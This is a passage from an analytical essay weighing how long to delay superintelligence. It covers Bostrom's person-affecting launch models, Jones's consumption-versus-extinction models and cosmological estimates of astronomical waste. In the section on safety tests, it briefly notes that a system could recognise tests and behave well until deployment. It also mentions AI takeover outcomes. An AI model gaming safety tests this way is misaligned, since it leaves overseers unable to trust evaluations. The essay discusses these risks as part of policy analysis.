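The last complication is that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them on the spot. One explanation is that people value extra years less when they already expect to have many. Bostrom takes a formula for this from health economics, where studies have asked people to choose between lives of different lengths. In the version he uses, doubling a person's remaining life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin toss is a bad bet. This adds one or two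 years to the wait in the table. But the studies concerned lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether the formula holds for a choice between 40 years and 1,400. Someone who saw little value in living past 150 would be much more cautious.

### Old and young, rich and poor

An average for the whole population hides very large differences. An 85-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 10 percent chance of dying each year. If launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, such a person should want to wait only while the risk is above about 48 percent. They should want an immediate launch if the risk is 20 percent, and a wait of only about four months if it is 50 percent.

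A healthy 20-year-old in the same country already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes for everyone after a successful launch. For now, waiting doesn't reduce this person's expected lifespan, and any fall in launch risk increases it. Their death rate will rise above the assumed rate as they age, but even at 40 it is only around 0.2 percent a year. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent, the 20-year-old should therefore be willing to wait more than 20 years. They might still prefer an earlier date because they want a better life sooner or because their parents are ill.

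Poor people also have more to gain from an early launch, partly because they usually die younger. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years. The gap in remaining years is smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom finds that it persists. But all his models assume that a successful launch lengthens everyone's life. A woman in a poor country who could never get the treatment would bear the same risk of extinction as everyone else without the main benefit, so on length of life alone, she should want no launch at all.

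Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the badly off gain most from one. His argument depends on who counts as badly off. The old get extra weight if it is people with few years left, whereas the young do if it is people who have lived only a short time so far.

Bostrom rejects the idea that people are worse off just because they have lived fewer years so far. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to favour the 10-year-old just for having lived less, since both face the same short life. He thinks it is more plausible to judge who is worse off by total lifespan. In rich countries, people now around 80 can expect the shortest total lives,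 because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already lived longer than most people will. Judging by total lifespan would therefore also favour an earlier launch there. In poor countries, where many children die, the result is less clear.

Another view is that about 70 years make a full life and further years add little. This would justify a much longer wait, because an early launch would risk young people's first 70 years for later ones that hardly count. Bostrom thinks this view appeals to people because old age now so often brings pain, illness and loneliness. If medicine could restore a 75-year-old to full health, and their friends and family were healthy too, it is hard to see why the next year would be worth less than an earlier one.

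### Pausing just before launch

The models so far have assumed that people could launch AGI today and that safety work proceeds at a steady rate. In a more detailed model, Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could deploy as AGI. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between then and large-scale deployment.

He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of Phase 2. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems and have to guess which of their methods will still work. Once the real system exists, they can test it under controlled conditions, look for the ways it fails and use it to help with the research. But they will probably solve the easiest problems first, and progress will then slow. In his scenarios, risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year during Phase 1. In Phase 2 it falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few weeks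 or months, 25 percent for about a year, roughly the Phase 1 rate for several years, and 2 percent after that.

The rule from the simple model shows why this leads to a short pause. When risk is falling at 70 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile if the risk is above 2 percent. This threshold rises to about 8 percent when risk is falling at 25 percent a year, and to 32 percent when it is falling at 5 percent a year. Suppose the risk is 20 percent when the system is ready. It falls at the 70 percent rate for three months, to about 15 percent, and then at the 25 percent rate for a year, to 11 percent. Progress then slows to 5 percent a year, and waiting longer does more harm than good because the risk is below the 32 percent threshold. The best launch date is therefore about 15 months after the system is ready.

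Bostrom's full version, which includes discounting, better lives and caution, also gives pauses of months or a few years in most scenarios. When he also lets people speed up Phase 1, doing so is often worthwhile. In one case AGI would normally take five years to arrive, but the best launch date is 1.3 years from now. As many people die during a year of Phase 1 as during a year of Phase 2, but time in Phase 1 improves the safety of the launch less than time early in Phase 2. This is the reasoning behind the paper's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

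The argument for hurrying through Phase 1 relies on the burst of safety progress, whose 70 percent rate is assumed rather than measured. That rate may be too optimistic if the most dangerous faults are hard to find, or if researchers cannot trust the system's help with its own safety. The argument also requires developers to take the pause. If they hurry to AGI and then deploy it at once because a rival is close behind, people get the higher risk without the safety gains that were supposed to justify it. Bostrom notes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a few months.

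Death rates might also change before the launch. If they change suddenly around the time AGI becomes possible, Bostrom thinks they are more likely to rise, for example because weaker AI systems help people make biological weapons. In his model, doubling the death rate to 5 percent a year shortens the best pause only a little. If medicine instead achieves the very low death rate he expects from superintelligence without its help, the best pause gets longer. The increase is not dramatic at a 3 percent discount rate, partly because most of the safety gains still come early. At 1.5 percent, the best pause can become long when the initial risk is high.

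A critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is, even though he says it could push the best date back considerably. Bostrom replied that research on ageing has made slow progress so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible.

### Letting safety tests decide

Fixing the length of the pause in advance makes little sense if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, the risk when AGI becomes available is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by a further fifth. The chance that the system fails a test equals its risk at that moment.

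Before any testing, the average risk is 50 percent. Safety work cuts this to 40 percent by the first test, which comes about ten weeks into the period of fastest progress. The estimate falls to 24 percent if the system passes and rises to 64 percent if it fails. One test therefore provides considerable evidence about whether a system is very dangerous. But a system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times out of ten and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times out of ten, so even a series of tests provides little evidence of which risk a system has.

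The best plan in this model is to launch if the system keeps passing its tests, usually within a year or two, and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that testing sometimes shortens the average wait and sometimes lowers the risk at launch, but it helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones. A system that could recognise a test and behave well until deployment might pass every time, and the developers would then launch sooner because of uninformative results.

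### Risking everyone's life at once

The most quoted number in the paper comes from its simplest model, in which a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is acceptable in return for 1,400 years of life. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. One reader concluded that it should then be just as acceptable to kill 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer it to the original gamble, because the survivors could have descendants.

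Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to develop. And some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These replies are fair, but they all rely on considerations the calculation leaves out. The later models also allow launching at large risks of extinction. In the basic model, if a starting risk of 50 percent falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when there is still a 32 percent chance that everyone dies.

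Another objection is that some outcomes could be worse than death. An AI that takes control, or a small group that controls the AI, might keep people alive in permanent servitude. Bostrom leaves these outcomes out of his launch risk. He argues that we can tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment because misaligned AI might not kill everyone, but that possibility could equally be a reason to tolerate less. For example, a 10 percent chance that a launch gives everyone 1,400 years of misery, as bad as the good outcome is good, would cancel out a 10 percent chance of the good outcome.

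### What people want besides a long life

Many readers objected that the models leave out much of what living people care about, such as whether their children will have good lives and whether the world will go on. Bostrom does discuss care for relatives, which can make old people more willing to wait but can also make young people want to hurry for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. This may be true of relatives who are alive now, but his argument doesn't cover the wish to have descendants or for humanity to survive. He replied that this wish belongs in an analysis of how to minimise extinction risk, which he had set aside.

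Even a modest concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. One reader suggested considering people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live after them. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. People who care only about their own lifespan would launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of 18.6 percent, and could expect to live about 910 more years. If they accepted about 820 instead, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of 6 percent, which is two-thirds lower.

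Another objection is that, by the same reasoning, a medieval population offered even a small chance of living 1,400 years should have staked humanity's existence on it, and we would probably not be here. One reply is that no earlier generation had a realistic chance of this kind. But the objection is to the principle, and on a strict person-affecting view the medieval gamble would have been right if the chance had been real.

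Bostrom told readers that he would not endorse the strict view all things considered, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view. He mentioned a "moral parliament", in which different ethical theories each have some of the votes. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to counting all possible future people equally, since they spend far more on current needs than on preventing distant harms. His critics replied that caring less about the future is very different from not caring whether it exists, and that any politician would call it a disaster if the whole world became infertile.

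This reply seems right. A person-affecting calculation generally favours an earlier and riskier launch than people would choose if they also thought about what comes after them.

### Who gets to decide

A heart patient can refuse surgery, but a company or government that launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of more than eight billion people, most of whom nobody has asked. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom thinks it is a serious failing that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, so he proposes requiring consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people would reject the kind of gamble that Bostrom's models support. He thinks overriding them on the grounds that they don't understand their own interests would be a particularly bad kind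 of paternalism.

Bostrom had answered a similar complaint from a forum reader. He wrote that the patient makes the final decision, but someone can still work out the odds to help them make it. He also expects that the actual decision will not come from an ideal or fully legitimate process, so he thinks it is useful to know which way to try to influence it.

Delay also raises a problem of consent, because people who die during a pause may not have agreed to it. A majority vote would not remove the conflict between old and young. Half the world's people are under about 31 and have little to lose by waiting. If everyone voted only to lengthen their own life, the young and middle-aged could easily outvote people in their eighties.

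Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of writing what reads like a case for moving fast while leaving himself able to answer any critic by saying that he only worked out what one ethical view implies. The accusation is partly fair. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. Yet he also condenses the findings into a practical motto, and he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only on a person-affecting view. When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper loosely as an argument for acceleration, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

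Polls give some idea of what Americans would choose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) cites polling in which 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. It also reports that about 60 percent supported the six-month pause proposed in 2023, and that 43 percent of respondents to a YouGov poll that year were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. The 64 percent figure comes from polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and employs two of the paper's seven authors, but the paper says a Reuters/Ipsos poll found much the same.

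These answers are evidence against the assumption that the public would welcome an early launch. They don't show how long people would be willing to wait, because the 64 percent endorsed a condition that doesn't mention any harm from waiting. A better survey would specify the risk of launching, how fast that risk was falling, how many people would die during each year of delay, and how likely respondents were to live longer if the launch succeeded. It would also have to include people outside the United States, and enough people over 80 to report their answers separately.

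## How much extinction risk economic growth and longer lives would justify

Bostrom's models count the lives of people now alive, and income matters in them only by making those lives better. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, starts from income. He asks how much risk of human extinction a planner deciding for everyone should accept in order to use an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year. The figures here come from the 2023 working paper version.

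### Weighing consumption against life

The planner first needs a measure of how good a year of life is for someone with a given level of consumption. Economists call this utility, and Jones uses a standard formula for it:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here c is yearly consumption, measured so that 1 is the current US average of about $40,000. The curvature parameter γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū determines how much better life is than death. When γ equals 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility never rises above ū, however high consumption goes.

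Jones sets ū using the value Americans place on avoiding small risks of death, which is about $250,000 per year of life, or roughly six times a year's consumption.

Suppose γ is 2. A year of life is then worth ūc − 1 times a year's consumption. This must equal 6 when c is 1, so ū is 7. Suppose also that the AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in each year it runs. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as a 10 percent increase in consumption is worth more than avoiding a 1 percent chance of extinction, which is true until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Solving 7c − 1 = 10 gives a c of 1.57. The planner therefore runs the AI until people are 57 percent richer, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total extinction risk of about 4 percent.

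With logarithmic utility, life becomes more valuable much more slowly as people get richer. A year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption, and the planner stops the AI when it is worth ten times. Consumption has to rise 55-fold to reach that limit, so the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the limit falls to five times a year's consumption. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns the AI on.

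### Why longer lives justify more risk than wealth

In a second model, all the extinction risk comes at launch, and Jones calculates the highest risk at which launching is still better than never launching. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives an average life of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once. AI may also halve the death rate, which raises the average life to 200 years.

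| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth would raise an average American's utility only from 6 to 7, the highest possible. If people would otherwise stay at 6 forever, the planner would accept up to a one-in-seven chance of extinction to reach 7. But ordinary growth will provide part of this improvement anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to one in 14, or 7.1 percent.

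Longer lives have no such ceiling. Lower mortality and extinction risk are, in Jones's words, "in the same units". The planner discounts the future by 2 percent a year, and half of that reflects deaths. At that rate, an endless future is worth 50 years of life today. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5 percent and makes the future worth 67 years. Since 50 is three-quarters of 67, the planner would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction for the longer lives alone. Faster growth adds a few percentage points.

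A delay could cost trillions of dollars in income, but avoiding that loss could still justify very little extinction risk if the people losing the income are already well off. The economic case against delay therefore depends mostly on AI's medical benefits, and there is still little evidence that AI reduces deaths.

The acceptable risk is sensitive to γ even between 1 and 2. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the pseudonymous writer harsimony (2024) says people's γ has been measured at around 1.5. With that value and the other assumptions unchanged, growth alone would justify a risk of about 10 percent, twice that for a γ of 2.

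Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much lower figure. They compare growth of 1.75 percent a year without AI with growth of 30 percent after an AI takes over the economy. With γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of only 0.28 percent. (Their text says 0.0028 percent, but their table gives 0.28.)

Most of the gap comes from the value placed on life. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. A year of life is then worth more than 400 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. With Jones's value, their growth and discount rates would justify an extinction risk of about 16 percent. Six is much closer to the value implied by how people behave, so the very low risk figures are weak evidence for caution.

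### If growth continues and a pause buys safety

In the first of the two models, the economy stops growing when the planner turns the AI off. Houlden's forum essay *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* instead lets consumption grow by 2 percent a year without AI. With 10 percent growth under AI, a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent and nearly logarithmic utility, the planner then runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, and the total risk falls from 31 to 14 percent. If γ is 2, the planner no longer uses the AI at all. Growth without AI makes less difference if AI brings 30 percent growth, because 2 percent is a poor substitute for that.

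Houlden also considers a six-month pause that reduces the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, with AI growth at 30 percent. The pause increases the discounted value of the future by 3.27 percent in the best case and reduces it by around 0.4 percent in the worst. It helps only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause reduces the yearly risk to 0.9 percent.

A more cautious planner, one with a high γ, gains less from a pause because they would run the AI for only a few years. The total risk is already small, so a slightly safer AI prevents few catastrophes. We can therefore infer little from this result about an AI that nobody can turn off after launch.

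When the planner can choose how long to pause, and risk falls by 10 percent with each year of waiting, the best pause is five years in one case and 13 years in another case with a lower discount rate. In the original essay, most other cases justified no pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had missed better solutions, and that under a corrected version pausing is best in some of those cases too.

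We can do a similar calculation with Jones's second model, where launch cannot be undone. We assume that γ is 2 and the launch risk is already small. If AI brings only faster growth, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points. If AI also halves the death rate, the threshold rises to about 0.6 points. Both thresholds are far below the acceptable risks in the table, which compares launching now with never launching.

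If launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, Jones's planner should wait about 13 years to launch AI that would halve the death rate, and about 30 years to launch AI that would bring only growth. Bostrom's basic model gives eight months for the same risks. The wait is much shorter partly because Bostrom assumes longer lives after launch and more deaths before it. Jones's planner also counts people born during the wait, who can still enjoy the benefits after others have died.

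### Spending money instead of waiting

If a pause is meant to make AI safer, paying for more research might provide the same safety without a delay. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimates how much such research would be worth to people who care only about their own lives.

US agencies value a life at around $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than US output per person of about $85,000 a year. Americans made a sacrifice of this kind during the Covid pandemic, when they gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

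The value of the spending also depends on how much risk it removes. In his main example, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years' time and that research could remove half of it. He also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

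These inputs are guesses, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. If people also gave weight to one future generation as large as the present one, the best level in the main example would rise from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

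In this model, money and time can partly replace each other. If the danger is five years away, optimal spending on safety is 16.9 percent of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.78 percent. If it is 20 years away, optimal spending is 10.2 percent a year, which leaves a risk of 0.62 percent. Extra time helps because people can spread the spending over more years and spend more in total, so a pause without any safety research would achieve nothing.

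Bostrom assumes the opposite, that risk falls with time regardless of spending. The truth is probably somewhere in between. A larger budget can pay for many experiments at once, but researchers often need the results of one experiment before they can design the next, and new researchers take years to train. Money is therefore a good substitute for delay when research is short of people or computing power, but not when each step depends on the last. Nobody has measured how much safety research falls into each category.

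The two models also allow a rough comparison between spending on safety and delaying AI. In Jones's main example, people spend more than one and a half times a year's GDP to reduce extinction risk by a third of a percentage point. By the earlier calculation, the same reduction would justify a delay of nearly two years if AI brought only growth, but only about six months if it also halved the death rate. Greater medical benefits from AI therefore make spending on safety more attractive relative to delay.

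### One planner for everyone

Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, rather than a single planner, to make these decisions. They think such people may be unusually willing to take risks or may feel that competitors leave them no choice. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, quotes Jones making a similar point about entrepreneurs. He also suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research, according to a Stanford article reprinted in Quality Digest (2026).

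The model also assumes that everyone consumes as much as the average American, but extra income is worth much more to poorer people. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much, about $20,000 a year, should accept a 10 percent risk for faster growth alone, compared with 4.9 percent for the average American. Much of the world's population lives on less than $20,000 a year, so the claim that lost consumption justifies little risk holds only for the well off. However, the poor have this reason to accept more risk only if the growth reaches them, and the model assumes that everyone's consumption rises at the same rate.

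Jones chose the halved death rate as an illustration, and he gives no evidence that AI would achieve it. If AI cut the death rate by only a tenth, the acceptable risk with 10 percent growth and a γ of 2 would be about 10 percent instead of 29. It would be about 12 percent if medicine could halve the death rate within 20 years without AI. A delay in the benefits would lower the acceptable risk less, to about 26 percent if AI took ten years after launch to halve the death rate.

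Jones's model counts future generations, but discounting limits their weight. If the discount rate falls towards zero and AI does nothing for mortality, the acceptable risk also falls towards zero, because even infinite wealth is not worth risking an endless future. If AI instead halves the death rate, the planner accepts a risk of more than 90 percent, because births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever.

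In another example, Jones keeps the number of births fixed and does not discount the future. Doubling the length of life then doubles the population, which justifies an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. But this example again compares launching AI with never launching it. If longer lives would arrive a few decades later anyway, people lose only the years of life they would have gained in those decades, and a planner who gives an endless future full weight should accept hardly any extra risk to avoid that loss.

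Heavy discounting also leads to a conclusion that few people who care about humanity's survival would accept. With a γ of 1.5 and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model accepts almost no risk of immediate extinction, but it would choose 30 percent growth followed by certain extinction if the extinction came at least 196 years later.

Jones acknowledges that his planner, like Bostrom's simplest model, treats a risk of extinction as no worse than the certain death of the same share of people. This assumption can greatly change the acceptable risk. In harsimony's version, where AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the acceptable risk is 52 percent if the planner simply adds up lives, but it can fall to 8 percent if each addition to the population counts for less than the one before, so that losing everyone is especially bad.

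## How much of the universe a year of delay puts out of reach

The losses described so far fall mostly on people living on Earth. Far more people could one day live elsewhere if humanity, or the machines it builds, settled other stars and galaxies. A delay could reduce their number because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies beyond reach and stars keep giving off energy that nobody uses. Bostrom calls the value lost by delaying settlement "astronomical waste."

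### Galaxies that pass out of reach

If someone on Earth points a laser at a distant galaxy tonight, the expansion of space will add to the distance the light has to cover. That expansion is speeding up. In the standard model of cosmology, distances between far-off galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years, and some galaxies are already too far away for the light ever to reach. If the expansion were slowing down, the light would eventually reach any galaxy, however far away.

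We can estimate the limit using a map that shows the galaxies at today's distances. If the real distances double every 12 billion years, the light crosses about 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years. Everything is then twice as far apart, so the light crosses half as much of the map in the next 12 billion years, then a quarter as much, and so on. The total never exceeds about 17 billion light years.

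In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates the distance exactly and gets 16.5 billion light years. He calls everything within this distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 percent of those in the observable universe.

A signal sent a year later gets about one light year less far on the map. This removes a thin shell from the edge of the affectable universe, containing about three galaxies, or one part in 5 billion of the total. Three is an average, because gravity holds many galaxies together in groups, and a whole group passes out of reach at once. Ord gives the losses for longer delays:

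| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our own Local Group would remain, because gravity keeps them together.

No spacecraft can travel as fast as light, but a slower craft loses nearly the same share of reachable galaxies to each year of delay. A craft that averages 10 percent of light speed can get a tenth as far as light in every direction, so it can reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, or about 20 million. A year's delay also reduces its range by a tenth as much as it reduces light's. The craft therefore still loses one part in 5 billion of the galaxies it could reach, or about one galaxy every 300 years.

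The craft has to keep up its average speed, though, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows anything that coasts. A craft that never fired its engines again could lose up to half its range. Below about 2 percent of light speed, the result also depends on how many galaxies are nearby, and below 0.2 percent a craft might never escape the Milky Way.

### Energy that stars waste

The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 joules every second, and nearly all of it escapes into empty space. Settlers who reach a star a year late miss a year of its light. The Sun has roughly 5 billion years left, so if starlight is the only energy settlers can use, a year's delay in reaching a similar star loses them about one part in 5 billion of its remaining energy. This is much the same as the loss from the expansion of the universe. The share lost is smaller for small red stars, which can burn for trillions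 of years.

The loss is far smaller if settlers can also use the matter in stars. Ord notes that stars will turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole turns 5.7 percent of its mass into light. The Sun turns about one part in 14 trillion of its mass into light each year, so settlers who could draw power from black holes would lose very little by missing a year of starlight. Nobody knows how to build a power station around a black hole.

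### From starlight to lives

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom converted this waste into a number of lives. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed that it contains 10^13 stars. Computers built around each star might perform 10^42 operations per second. If simulating a human brain takes 10^17 operations per second, the supercluster could support

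10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38 people at once.

If each person lives for a century, a century of delay prevents 10^38 potential lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay prevents roughly 10^29.

Bostrom also made a more cautious estimate that excluded simulated people. If 10^10 biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them, and the loss would be more than 10^13 lives per second of delay.

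Only the number of stars comes from astronomy, and it is a rough figure. The computing power per star comes from an unpublished manuscript about computers that would surround a star, and it relies on nanotechnology that nobody has built. Estimates of the brain's processing power vary widely. Bostrom's 10^17 is near the top of the range, and a lower figure would mean more lives. The estimate also assumes that a simulated brain has experiences. If it does not, the 10^29 lives should not be counted, and only the biological estimate is left. That estimate relies on a guess of 10 billion people per star, which is more than now live on Earth, and most of them would need artificial habitats.

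Bostrom argues that the exact numbers don't matter because even the lowest is enormous, but the total number of possible lives is enormous too. On the larger estimate, a year's delay means 10^36 fewer lives, while a civilisation of the same size that lasted 10 billion years would contain 10^46. The loss is again a tiny share of the total, one part in 10 billion.

The calculation also treats any lives not lived this year as permanently lost. This is right if stars burn out on a fixed schedule and starlight is the only source of energy. If settlers could store matter and use it when they liked, a late start would mostly postpone those lives.

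### Whether later AI means later settlement

Bostrom assumed that if technology advanced a second sooner, settlement would begin a second sooner. This applies to AI only if the lack of advanced AI is what delays settlement.

A craft travelling between groups of galaxies would have to survive for millions of years, slow down when it arrived and build a new outpost from local materials. Ord expects such journeys to be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. Machines that repair and copy themselves would be better suited to them. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes earlier work which found that a civilisation with suitable technology could use the resources of one solar system to send craft across a sizeable part of the visible universe.

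If superintelligence designed these machines soon after it arrived, delaying AI by a year would delay every later step by a year. Even if the voyages took billions of years, their length would not reduce the loss, just as slow clinical trials do not by themselves reduce the deaths from a delay in medicine.

But something other than AI might determine the launch date. Suppose governments need 50 years to agree on who may settle which parts of space, and AI cannot speed up the talks. If AI would otherwise arrive in ten years, a year's delay would put no galaxies out of reach. Or suppose settlement first requires a large industry in space. People could build some of it during a pause in AI, making up part of the lost time.

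Settlers might also wait on purpose. Waiting a century would put about one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies out of reach, while travelling at 51 rather than 50 percent of light speed would add about 6 percent. A civilisation that wanted to reach as many galaxies as possible would therefore launch only when its craft had almost stopped improving. Developing AI sooner would probably bring that date forward, but not necessarily by the same number of years.

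Ordinary technological progress also limits the loss. If people could build such craft within 1,000 years without advanced AI, never developing it would delay settlement by at most 1,000 years and put about one part in 5 million of the reachable galaxies out of reach. It is unknown whether they could. A one-year delay in settlement for each year without AI is therefore closer to an upper limit than a best guess, unless the delay in AI causes some further harm.

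### If dark energy is weakening

The loss of three galaxies a year also depends on how the universe expands for the rest of time. Ord assumes that the density of dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, never changes. Cosmologists use w for the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, and a constant density means that w is exactly −1.

Ord explains how the future would differ with other values of w. If w stayed between −1 and −1/3, the expansion would keep accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies would be within reach, much as in his calculation. If it stayed between −1/3 and 0, a signal from Earth would eventually reach any galaxy. Below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms, so settlers would have much less time.

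When Ord was writing, measurements put w within about 10 percent of −1. Since then, several groups have found signs that w changes over time. The most influential evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. In 2025 its researchers combined their second set of results with observations of supernovae (exploding stars) and of radiation left over from the early universe. The combined data favoured changing dark energy at 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which collection of supernovae they used. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 3-sigma result about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually want 5 sigma before they announce a discovery.

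The strongest of these results, at 4.2 sigma, fell to about 3.2 after a reanalysis of its supernovae, according to *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The same paper merges two large collections into a sample of 2,884 supernovae and gets 3.3 sigma. Its Bayesian comparison, which penalises a theory for having more adjustable numbers, only weakly favours dark energy that changes over time. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis from the South Pole Telescope, gets less than 3 sigma with two of the three supernova samples.

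Critics also suspect a mistake in the supernova data. Universe Today's *Is Dark Energy Actually Evolving?* describes an argument by the physicist Slava Turyshev that an error of just 0.02 magnitudes in the supernovae's measured brightness could explain the mismatch. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, combined the full Dark Energy Survey with DESI and the early radiation and found 3.0 sigma, or 2.6 without supernovae. An error in supernova brightness therefore cannot explain the whole signal, but the remaining signal is too weak to settle the matter. In November, Mukherjee and More (2026), in *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear*, found 2.4 sigma with a different combination of data that leaves out the early radiation.

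Experts disagree about how strong this evidence is. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era*, a review by Li, Du and colleagues (2026), calls it "far from conclusive", but the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans says she is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected (Schilling 2026, *Dark energy could be fading*). DESI's full five-year analysis should come out in 2027 (Centrum.cz, *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*).

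If dark energy is weakening, the effect on the cost of delay could be large. Most of these studies use the formula

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today, w₀ is the present value of w, and wₐ describes how it changes. The best fit in *Supernovae Unite* has a w₀ of −0.86 and a wₐ of −0.60. If the formula also held in the future, w would rise past −1/3 when the universe was about 1.9 times its present size, in roughly 10 billion years. In a similar model, *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) finds that w eventually reaches large positive values. The acceleration would then end, and a year's delay would put no galaxy permanently out of reach.

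But researchers chose the formula to describe the past, and other theories that fit the same data lead to different futures. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in one model, the data show a 93.8 percent preference for a future change in dark energy that may end with the universe collapsing. If the collapse were 50 billion years away, a year's delay would use up one part in 50 billion of the remaining time, an even smaller share than in Ord's calculation.

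### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation that wants to do as much computing as possible might do better to save its resources, even if it could start using them today. They call this strategy aestivation, after animals that sleep through hot summers, and suggest it may explain why we see no aliens.

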